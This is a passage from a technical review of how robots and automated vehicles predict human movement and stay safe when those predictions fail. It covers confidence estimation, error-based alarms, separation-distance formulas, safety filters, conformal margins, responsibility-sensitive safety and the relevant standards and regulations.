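The robot has detected that its model is wrong, but it still can't predict where she is going. At β = 0, the model treats her heading as random at every step, so it predicts that she will wander near her present position. The probability it assigns to her being within a metre of her true position two seconds later rises from 0.04% at β = 10 to about 2% at β = 0, which is enough to affect a planner with a 1% limit.

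The length of a time step also affects how cautious the robot becomes. With half-second steps at β = 0, the person's predicted position after two seconds is typically 1.4 metres from her present one. With steps of a tenth of a second, the distance is 0.6 metres, because more of the random turns cancel out. Designers who shorten the time steps to get finer predictions could therefore make a low-confidence robot less cautious without intending to.

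Shorter steps also give the software more observations per second, but those observations may not be independent. A person who keeps the same heading for a second has probably made one decision. If the software counts ten measurements of that decision as ten separate pieces of evidence, its estimate of whether the person is behaving as predicted will change too fast.

### Why older steps count for less

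Suppose she first takes ten steps straight towards the goal, at 0°, before turning off to the drinks machine. Each of these steps is 7.2 times as likely at β = 10 as at β = 0, so when she turns, the odds in favour of β = 10 are about 390 million to 1. By the formula above, she would have to take 21 steps at −45°, more than ten seconds of walking, before β = 0 became the more likely value.

Fisac and colleagues avoid this by assuming that β can change over time. Between observations, the software moves the probabilities slightly closer together, which gradually reduces the influence of older steps. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write a rule of this kind as

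$$b_{\text{before}}^{t}(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\, b_{\text{after}}^{t-1}(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b^{0}(\beta)$$

Here $b_{\text{after}}^{t-1}$ is the belief after the last observation, $b_{\text{before}}^{t}$ is the belief just before the next one, and $b^0$ is the starting belief. The constant ε sets how fast earlier observations lose influence on the belief.

With ε = 0.05 and an even starting belief, the probability of β = 0 is never below 2.5% when a new observation arrives. After the turn, it passes 50% at the fourth step, which takes two seconds instead of ten. A larger ε would shorten this further, but the robot would also discount past evidence that its model had failed more quickly.

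### Simulated flights around recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. In one set-up, people walked straight to a goal listed in the robot's model. In another, they had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map. The third was the walk to two listed goals and back to an unlisted one. The researchers replayed each walk in a simulation while a drone flew through the same space. They compared inferring the confidence β with fixing it at 0.05 and at 10, and measured the drone's travel time and its smallest horizontal distance from the person.

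When people walked straight to a known goal, the three versions of the drone performed similarly on both measures. With the spill, the drone that inferred β kept further from people than the other two and arrived sooner. With the unlisted goal, it kept a similar distance to the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

With the spill, the drone came closer to people at β = 0.05 than with inferred confidence, which is odd because a low β should make it cautious. One possible reason is the random wandering described above. A model with β close to zero underestimates how far a person will get by walking steadily in one direction.

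The test was also easy. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second in a space less than four metres wide, and it met one person at a time. The people's movements had been recorded beforehand, so they could not react to the drone. Their positions came from motion capture, which is more precise than the sensors on most robots. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

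Fisac and colleagues' planner tends to underestimate the risk of collision. It should consider the chance of a collision at any time during a flight, but this takes too long to compute, so it uses the highest risk at any single moment. If a path has a 0.8% risk at each of five moments, the planner estimates 0.8% and accepts the path under a 1% limit. If the five risks were independent, the true figure would be 3.9%. The real error would usually be smaller, because a person who is in the way at one moment is likely to be in the way at the next. Fisac and colleagues argue that the drone keeps replanning and can change course as the estimated risk grows, but this helps only while the drone still has time to get out of the way.

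### How quickly a robot could notice

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could detect that its model of a person is wrong. It combines the person's position and the robot's belief into a single state, which changes with every step the person takes. An algorithm then searches for the walk that would raise the robot's belief in β = 0 fastest.

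In the simulated bookshop, the model predicts that a person will head for the door. She walks at 0.6 metres per second or stands still, and the robot observes her about every 0.45 seconds. The robot assigns probabilities only to β = 0 and β = 1, starting at 50% each. The probability of β = 0 took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to reach 90%, depending on where she started, and she could walk between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time. These are best cases, in which her steps are as informative as possible, so detection would usually take longer with a real person.

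Detection was fastest in the open space near the door, where the person could walk directly away from it. In a cramped corner, any step she could take might also have been the start of a walk to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious around people in such places. They add that a robot must replan at intervals shorter than the shortest detection time to react quickly enough to unexpected behaviour.

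Detection also took longer when the robot started with more confidence in its model. In the example of the walk to the drinks machine, the software needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure that β = 0, and each step multiplies the odds by 2.6. This takes three steps from even odds, five if the initial probability of β = 0 is 10%, and eight if it is 1%, by which time she has walked 5.6 metres. Designers may still prefer to start with high confidence if most people follow the model, because low confidence makes the robot hesitate at the beginning of every encounter.

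The same analysis can find the longest time instead of the shortest. In one simulation, a robot car wanted to turn left while an oncoming driver might either go straight on or turn. When the robot's contingency planner committed to one possibility after a third of a second, the cars collided in many runs. If the robot started out considering both possibilities equally likely, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, where a negative gap means that they overlapped. When the planner waited for the longest time that the robot might need to become 90% sure, the smallest gap averaged 0.55 metres, and the robot also got closer to its destination. However, that longest time was calculated only for drivers whose every action had a probability of at least 27% under the model. A driver who took less probable actions could keep the robot uncertain for longer.

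Faster computers have removed one source of delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimates β and the goal together on a graphics processor. It simulates many walkers at once, each with a goal and a β drawn from the current belief. The method makes a new prediction every eight milliseconds, or 125 per second, which is about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. It ran on a real robot among several people, whereas earlier demonstrations had included at most two. However, a person must still walk for a second or more before their steps reveal that the model is wrong.

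### Widening a neural network's predictions

A learned model usually has no β to estimate, so Nakamura and Bansal added one to its output. They used Trajectron++, a network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes the spread. Their software divides the covariance by β:

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\right)$$

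At β = 1, the network's prediction is unchanged. At 0.03, the lowest value tested, its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large. After each observed action, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of these two values, then sets β to their probability-weighted average.

Confidence can fall very quickly under this rule. Suppose the network predicts no acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the driver accelerates at 2 m/s². That acceleration is about 400 times as likely under the widened prediction as under the original, so a single observation raises the probability of low confidence from 50% to 99.8%. Confidence returns more slowly, because even an action that matches the prediction exactly is only 5.8 times as likely under the original prediction as under the widened one.

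Nakamura and Bansal tested this on two scenes from the nuScenes dataset. In both, the robot car approached a junction at 21 metres per second. In one scene, a stationary car began a U-turn from the rightmost lane, but the network had predicted that it would stay still or move slowly. In the other, a driver went past a stop sign while the surrounding cars waited, but the network had predicted that this driver would wait too. They chose these scenes because such behaviour is rare in the dataset.

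| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the robot detected a possible collision, original predictions | Same, widened predictions |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

The difference of about 42 metres gave the robot two more seconds. With the widened predictions, it braked moderately and stopped before the junction, whereas with the original predictions it braked as hard as it could and still hit the other car.

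Two scenes are very little evidence, and the researchers chose the lowest β by hand so that the robot would drive safely in both. They did not report how often the method would make the robot brake for drivers who were behaving normally.

The widened prediction also leaves out many of the actions a driver could take. To compute where the other car could go, the software uses only the central 7.5% of the distribution for each action. At the lowest confidence, this covers actions within about half of the network's original standard deviation from the mean. The set of reachable positions still becomes large, because the software assumes that the driver may hold such an action for three seconds.

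### Alarms based on past errors

Some detectors use only the sizes of a predictor's errors, so they can work with any network. Unlike ensembles and classifiers, which can give a warning before the person moves, they have to wait for errors to occur. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total $W$ and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold:

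$$W_t = \max\left(W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)},\; 0\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $f$ is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions, and $g$ is their distribution after conditions change. Errors more typical of changed conditions raise the total, and others lower it. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long period of good predictions does not delay the alarm. This serves the same purpose as forgetting older steps in the estimate of β.

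Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar conditions and 2 metres after a change, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both cases. Each 2-metre error then adds 2 to the total. If designers accept one false alarm in 100 observations, the threshold is 4.6 and the alarm comes at the third such error. If they accept only one in 1,000, the threshold is 6.9 and the alarm comes at the fourth. Even that rate may be too high, because at two observations per second it produces a false alarm about every eight minutes for each person the robot tracks, or every 50 seconds if it tracks ten people.

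Designers seldom know $g$ in advance. Guo and colleagues propose assuming that errors grow by at least a minimum amount. In one test, the errors grew by 2.5. The detector detected the growth when the assumed minimum was 1, but not when it was 5 or 10, so a low guess is safer.

A single threshold may not suit every kind of traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group even in familiar conditions, and often switch between the two in city traffic. Its detector estimates which group the latest error belongs to, and keeps a separate total and threshold for each group. The detector took 8.2 steps on average to detect a change when it was given the new distribution of errors, and 12.4 when it was not. In nuScenes, where each step is half a second,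 these delays would be about four and six seconds.

The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases, which by the paper's definition means about one false alarm every 29 observations. In another of its tests, on simulated sequences, false alarms occurred about once every 2,200 observations, with a delay of 11 steps. Because the rates differ so much, designers would have to measure the rate on their own robot.

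*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a newer detector that does not need to know or guess the distribution after a change. It compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs that occur in familiar conditions, so it can detect a change in how errors follow one another even if their average size stays the same. The paper reports delays 15% to 35% shorter than those of the best earlier method with a similar number of false alarms. The detector is described as checking errors in blocks of 50, yet the reported delay is about 17 steps, so the delay may have been measured on a version with overlapping blocks.

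When its threshold was set to catch 95% of the changed cases, the new detector raised false alarms in 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method had rates of 36%, 43% and 51%. This is a clear improvement, but a robot that stopped relying on its predictions in about a quarter or more of normal cases would get little benefit from an accurate network.

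The evidence for both detectors has the same gaps. The researchers created the changed conditions artificially by altering recorded paths. In the 2026 study, the alterations averaged half a metre and more than doubled the prediction errors. The researchers tested the detectors with two older networks, GRIP++ and FQA, so it is not known how well the detectors would work with the large transformers now in use. A robot also cannot calculate the average error over a whole prediction until the predicted period ends, which takes six seconds for the nuScenes predictions. It could score just the first second of each prediction instead, but errors are smallest there.

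### Sudden moves, noise and needless caution

All of these methods respond only after the person does something unexpected, so they cannot warn of a sudden first move. A worker who has walked predictably for several seconds gives the robot strong evidence that its predictions are reliable. If she then turns towards a robot 0.7 metres away, she reaches it within a single half-second step. In the example with forgetting, the belief in β = 0 would still be only 7% at that point.

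Noise in the measurements can look like unexpected behaviour. Suppose a robot measures each position with a typical error of 10 centimetres along each axis. If the person moves 0.7 metres in a half-second step, the robot would choose the wrong one of the eight headings about 6% of the time. These errors do little harm, because the next correct reading more than makes up for each one. Over a tenth of a second, the person moves only 14 centimetres, and about two thirds of the headings would be wrong. The software would then lower its confidence in a model that was working well. Designers can smooth the measurements or use longer steps, but both delay detecting a real change.

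An alarm can be correct and still not matter to the robot's decision. Nakamura and colleagues' regret measure would identify such alarms, but only after people have acted. During operation, a robot could check whether the widened prediction reaches its planned path and ignore the alarm if it does not.

Frequent alarms are a particular problem in crowds. If each of ten people independently appears unpredictable 10% of the time, at least one of them does so 65% of the time. A robot that stops whenever it has low confidence in its predictions about anyone would then be stopped most of the time.

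## Planning motion that stays safe when a prediction is wrong

A robot needs at least one unexpected step, and often several, to notice that its model of a person is wrong. Until then, the person's safety depends on the robot moving in a way that is safe even if its prediction is wrong. The most cautious planners allow for everything a person could physically do, but they keep the robot slowed or stopped much of the time. Less cautious planners let the robot move faster but don't protect against some of the things a person could do.

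### The separation distance around an industrial arm

Factories already use worst-case planning, under the name of speed and separation monitoring. A scanner or camera measures the distance between an arm and the nearest person, and the arm slows down or stops before she gets too close. No model predicts where she is going. The formula for the distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, absorbed that specification and put the formula in a binding annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its terms:

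$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. $S_r$ is the distance the robot moves during its reaction time, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it assumes she approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so $S_h = 1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$, where $T_r$ is the reaction time and $T_s$ the stopping time.

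Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and a $C$ of 0.25 metres. With these values the arm brakes for 0.4 seconds, so she has 0.55 seconds to approach. If each position error is 2 centimetres, the distance is

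$$S_p = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 1.52 \text{ m}$$

More than half of this comes from the worker's own movement. The same formula gives the highest safe speed at any distance. When she is 1 metre away, the arm may approach her at about 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.53 metres it must stand still. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule that some installations use. The arm runs at full speed while an outer warning field is empty, slows in proportion to how close a person in that field is, and stops when someone enters an inner protective field.

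The calculation still assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walk, and some workers run. A worker who runs at 3 metres per second from 1.52 metres away reaches the arm after about 0.4 seconds, while the arm is still moving at nearly 0.4 metres per second. Researchers also assume different speeds. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, assume 2 metres per second once a person is within half a metre. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8, which halves $S_h$, because the work area is small.

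The robot's own stopping time can be uncertain too. An arm bolted to the floor brakes in much the same way every time, but a humanoid robot has to keep its balance as it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The researchers could therefore base the safety distance on the worst stop they measured, but they could not certify that distance.

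In a simulation, Parma and colleagues measured how much this caution slows a robot arm. The arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds while the software replayed a person's recorded movements nearby. With standard monitoring, the arm ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and finished 41 laps. The researchers then used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close she would come during an emergency stop, and let the arm swerve slightly. It finished 789 laps but reached 93% of its planned points instead of all of them.

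Much of that gain probably came from replacing the worst case with a short-term prediction that the person will keep her current acceleration until the arm has stopped. In a test with a real arm, someone who moved in quickly was sometimes closer than the minimum distance while the arm was still moving towards her. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger $C$ to address this, but that would lose some of the time saved.

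### The same caution on a street

A car is heavier and faster than an arm, so the worst case costs it more. Take a car at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs

$$13.4 \times 0.3 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} = 4.02 + 12.83 \approx 16.9 \text{ m}$$

to stop. If a pedestrian sets off towards the lane when the car is slightly closer than that, it cannot stop before it reaches her path. At full speed it covers the 16.9 metres in 1.26 seconds, and in that time a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 2.5 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within 2.5 metres of its lane, whatever she seemed about to do.

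For a pedestrian standing $d$ metres from the lane, the highest safe speed is $14\,(d/2 - 0.3)$ metres per second:

| Distance from the lane | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 13.3 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0 m/s |

These speeds only ensure that the front of the car has passed before she arrives, so allowing for the car's length would lower them further. On a street with a narrow pavement, the car would creep past nearly everyone and stop for anybody waiting at the kerb. Human drivers pass such people at normal speed because they expect them to stay where they are. That expectation is a model of human behaviour, and a robot car that has to keep up with traffic needs one too.

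### Reachable sets and safety filters

The arm and the car are simple cases of a more general calculation. A reachable set shows only where a person could be, and the planner must also know whether the robot, at its present speed, can still avoid her. Engineers treat this as a game in which the robot tries to prevent a collision and the person tries to cause one. A lecture from a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, Intent Robotics Lab's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, writes it as

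$$V(x) = \max_{\pi_R}\,\min_{\pi_H}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(x(t))$$

Here $x$ is the state of the robot and the person together, $\pi_R$ and $\pi_H$ are their strategies, and $\ell$ measures how far they are from a collision, where a value of zero or less means they have collided. $V$ is therefore the smallest value $\ell$ reaches if the robot acts as well as possible and the person as badly as possible. The states where $V$ is above zero form the safe set. For the arm, these are the combinations of distance and speed that leave it room to stop.

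A safety filter is software that keeps the robot inside this set. While the robot is well inside, any planner can control it, including a neural network that nobody can fully inspect. Near the edge, the filter takes over and applies the evasive action computed from the game. A wrong prediction can then make the robot inefficient but cannot cause a collision, as long as the sensors work and the person stays within the assumed physical limits.

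The calculation requires a lot of computing power. A car's state takes four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), so a grid with 100 values for each has 100 million points. With a second car there are eight numbers and $10^{16}$ points. Engineers can use neural networks to approximate the solution, but this weakens the guarantee. The result also overstates the danger. In one of the lecture's examples, a robot car abandons a merge and swerves away from a driver who is making room for it.

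A control barrier function is a cheaper basis for a filter. Designers choose a function $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, and require that it never fall too fast:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + h \ge 0$$

The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) set $h$ to the squared distance between robot and person, minus 1, to keep them at least a metre apart. When they are 2 metres apart and approaching each other at speed $c$, $h$ is 3 and falls at a rate of $4c$. The filter lets $h$ fall by at most 3 per second at that distance, so it permits a closing speed of up to 0.75 metres per second. The filter then searches for the permitted action closest to the planner's choice.

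The closing speed includes the person's movement, which the filter has to predict. Suppose the model predicts that she will stand still, so the filter lets the robot approach at 0.75 metres per second. If she walks towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the true closing speed is 1.25 metres per second, and the condition no longer holds. Subtracting a margin of 2 from the left-hand side would have limited the robot to 0.25 metres per second, which is just slow enough. Designers must therefore decide how large a prediction error the filter should tolerate.

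### Guarding only against sufficiently likely actions

One compromise keeps the worst-case game but limits what the person may do in it. The robot guards only against actions to which the human model gives a probability of at least ε:

$$\{\,u_H : P(u_H \mid \text{history}) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

Bansal and colleagues proposed this for people walking in 2020. "Deception Game" (Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to driving, with predictions from the transformer MTR. The game also includes how the robot's beliefs will change as it watches the other driver, who might mislead it.

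In the earlier example of the open hall, when a person was walking to the goal at 0°, the model gave more than 1% probability only to that heading and the two beside it. If ε is 1%, the robot guards against these three of the eight headings and can use the rest of the hall freely. The three include −45°, so the robot also guards against the person who set off that way to the drinks machine, even though the model was confident she was going elsewhere. The exact probabilities matter less than in ordinary planning, because the method uses them only to decide which actions to include.

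The robot does not guard against actions that the model wrongly gives a probability below ε, such as a 90° turn by the person. If confidence in the model fell, the robot would guard against all eight headings again, but only after the person had taken her first unexpected step. The method is therefore weakest when the person does something the model fails to capture. Lowering ε leaves fewer such actions unguarded but brings the robot closer to planning for the worst case.

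The threshold's effect also depends on how finely the designers divide up the actions. With a β of zero, each of eight headings has a probability of 12.5%, but each of 800 headings has only 0.125%. All 800 fall below a threshold of 1%, so the robot guards against none of them, even though its model is at its most uncertain. Designers can avoid this by having the robot guard against the most likely actions that together make up, say, 99% of the probability.

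### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a model's past errors. It works with any human model, hand-built or learned, and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose the designers record 99 encounters in the factory hall that were not used in training. For each one, they measure how far the worker was from her predicted position after two seconds, then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They want a margin that the next worker's error will exceed at most 10% of the time.

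If the next encounter is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to fall into any of 100 places, which are below the smallest error, above the largest, or between two neighbours. Only ten of those places lie above the 90th error. If the 90th error is 0.8 metres, the robot keeps out of a circle with that radius around the predicted position. In general, for $n$ recorded cases and a permitted miss rate δ, the margin is the error with rank

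$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives the 99th error, which is the largest recorded. For 0.1%, it gives the 100th, which does not exist, so the guarantee does not hold for any finite margin. A finite margin for a miss rate of $\delta$ needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ cases. A miss rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs at least 99,999 cases, and with exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error among them.

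Showing the same rate with the rule of three took 300,000 clean encounters. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of recordings the designers might have collected. With one particular set, the true miss rate can be above the target. For 99 cases and a target of 10%, it typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points.

The guarantee is also an average over people. If 5% of workers run, the margin could be too small for all of them and for about 5% of the others, and the overall failure rate would still be 10%. Designers can calibrate separately for runners, but they need enough recordings of runners to do so.

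The guarantee weakens further under distribution shift, when new encounters no longer resemble the recorded ones. The robot can cause this shift itself, since people may walk differently around it once it starts keeping a larger distance. Adaptive versions of the method widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after a run of successes. They can hold the long-run miss rate near its target as conditions change, but they adapt to a new risk only after a prediction has failed.

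### Conformal risk control in simulated crowds

Gonzales and colleagues combined this idea with the barrier filter. They subtract a margin λ from the safety condition and choose λ by conformal risk control, which limits the average size of a loss instead of the number of misses. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is the amount by which the prediction error in case $i$ exceeds the margin. The software picks the smallest λ that satisfies

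$$\frac{1}{n_w+1}\sum_{i} w_i L_i(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n_w+1} \le \alpha$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger for later time steps, $n_w$ is their sum, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and α is the permitted average, which the researchers set to 0.01. They then trained a small network to estimate λ from the current scene, so that the robot is more careful when people are hard to predict.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot moving through a crowd, with a neural network trained on pedestrian recordings as the human model. Each method made 500 runs, 100 in each of five layouts:

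| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without a margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Planner that samples many possible motions | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| Filter with a fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Filter with an adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented more than 90% of the collisions that happened without one, and the robot still usually reached its goal. With the fixed margin, the robot collided more often and mostly failed to arrive in time. This is good evidence for adjusting caution to the scene. But even with the adaptive margin, the robot hit someone in 3% of runs, which makes it far from usable, and it broke its safety condition in 53%.

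Part of the reason is that the guarantee covers a single time step. The researchers aimed for 99% safety per step, and each run of their simpler test, in which the robot met one person head-on, had 80 steps. If the steps were independent, a robot that met the target exactly would break the condition at least once in 55% of runs. The proof of the 99% figure also requires adding a margin of at least 1 to λ, which the controller they describe appears to leave out. Including it would cut the permitted closing speed at 2 metres in the earlier example from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second.

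Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the network estimates λ imperfectly, so the guarantee does not fully hold in practice, and that a distribution shift would make the results worse. They also calibrated the margin on simulated encounters in which the learned model generated the people's movements. If the model never generates a sudden sprint, the calibration cannot enlarge the margin to allow for one.

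With equal weights and a $B$ of 1, this method needs the same 99,999 cases to reach an α of 1 in 100,000. Unequal weights make this target harder to reach. If each earlier step counts for 1% less than the next, $n_w + 1$ can never exceed 100, however many recordings there are, so α can't go below 0.01.

### Bounds on what other road users may reasonably do

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, takes its limits from rules about reasonable behaviour. For a car that follows another, the smallest safe gap is

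$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The required gap assumes that the rear car, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at up to $a$ during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, $a$ = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is about 40 metres. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. If every road user kept to the rules and the bounds, there would be no collisions of the kinds the rules cover.

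A shared set of bounds on road users' behaviour would let regulators check companies' cars and let competitors check one another's. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must include, such as how fast other road users may move, how hard they may brake and how slowly they may react. It leaves the numerical values to developers and authorities.

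Critics can object that such bounds are hand-built hypotheses about people, with the same weakness as a list of goals. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap in the example grows from 40 to 45 metres, and a car following at 40 metres may hit it. Someone has to choose the braking limit, and if they base it on recordings, the rarest behaviour will be missing from the recordings too.

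The usual reply is that setting a bound requires much less knowledge than making a prediction. Engineers don't need to know where a person is going or why, only the limits she will almost never exceed. There are few bounds, anyone can read them, and a regulator can change one without retraining a network. After a crash, investigators can check which bound someone exceeded.

This reply is convincing for cars that follow one another, where physics limits braking and there are plenty of measurements. It is weaker for pedestrians, because a bound that covers a running child makes the car plan for the worst case at the kerb again, while a reasonable bound leaves the child out. Readable assumptions also offer no protection if nobody reviews them. Uber's engineers could have read the rule that gave jaywalking pedestrians no goal, but it was still in the software when the car struck a pedestrian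 in Tempe.

### Learned driving systems with a separate check

Companies now combine these approaches. A learned system proposes a path, and separate software checks it against rules and can replace it with a simpler manoeuvre. Mobileye uses RSS this way in its own driving systems. In January 2026, Nvidia presented another version for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must stay attentive. A learned system does most of the driving, while a conventional one with traceable, largely hand-written logic runs beside it. An evaluator switches control to the conventional system when the learned system's confidence is too low.

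Waymo's published design from 2025 represents objects and road features explicitly, alongside the network's internal numbers, so that software can check a planned path against them while the car is moving. The network that generates the path also generates some of the signals used to check it.

Such a check adds more safety when it fails in different situations from the system it checks. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 encounters, and the check misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the planner's failures come from a perception error that also makes the check miss the dangerous path, one gets through at least once in 10,000 encounters, which is a hundred times as often.

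*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot whose camera mount has shifted after a knock. An obstacle appears farther from the robot's path than it is, so the planner chooses a route that passes too close to it, and a collision monitor that uses the same position estimate accepts the route. A second sensor on a separate mount could reveal the error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned model that plans and the part that evaluates its plans can similarly make the same error because they share data and internal representations. A rule-based check avoids some of these shared errors, but if it gets its list of pedestrians from the same perception network as the planner, it cannot protect someone the network has missed.

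Even a working safety check needs a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. When Parma and colleagues' software finds no action that satisfies its safety condition, it commands maximum braking. That is sensible for a robot arm bolted in place, but a car that stops in a junction may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog, NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

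### What standards and regulators require

Factories have the most detailed requirements. Under ISO 10218-2:2025, as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, the company that installs a robot must calculate the separation distance with the binding formula if it relies on monitoring, or measure the forces if it allows contact. It must also give the user the robot's stopping distances. The standard does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a robot arm in a shop or a delivery robot on a pavement.

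For roads, UN Regulation 157 sets numerical tests for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. A car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. If another vehicle cuts in front, the car has to avoid it whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ s}$$

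where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference in metres per second. With that much warning, a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared can just slow to the other vehicle's speed before reaching it. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation applies whether the human model is hand-built or learned, but its bounds describe moderate behaviour. Five kilometres per hour is 1.4 metres per second, the walking pace of the worker in the factory hall, so the test shows little about someone who runs.

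Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a general standard that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details to later rules. In the United States, NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The Streetsblog article argues that these standards should test how a car drives in ordinary conditions and whether it detects a situation it was not designed for and responds safely. Such a test would show more directly than an average crash rate how a car handles cases its models do not capture, although testers can stage only situations they have thought of.

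### Limiting the harm of a collision

When every precaution fails, the robot's speed and weight and what it is carrying determine how badly it hurts someone. ISO 10218-2:2025 therefore permits contact between an arm and a worker if the force stays low enough, and its annexes list limits for 29 regions of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that engineers convert such a limit into a maximum speed. They treat the body region as a spring with stiffness $k$ and require that the impact compress it with no more than the permitted force $F_{\max}$:

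$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. With a limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 10 and 40 kilograms, the arm may move at up to 0.31 metres per second. If its effective mass were 2.5 kilograms, it could move at up to 0.58 metres per second.

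Bricher and Müller combined this limit with the separation distance. Their system uses cameras and neural networks to locate a worker's body parts. When one comes too near, the robot slows instead of stopping, to a speed at which contact would stay within the limit for that part. In a screwdriving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. The method also makes safety depend on learned perception, because a network that misclassified a head as an arm could allow the robot to move too fast.

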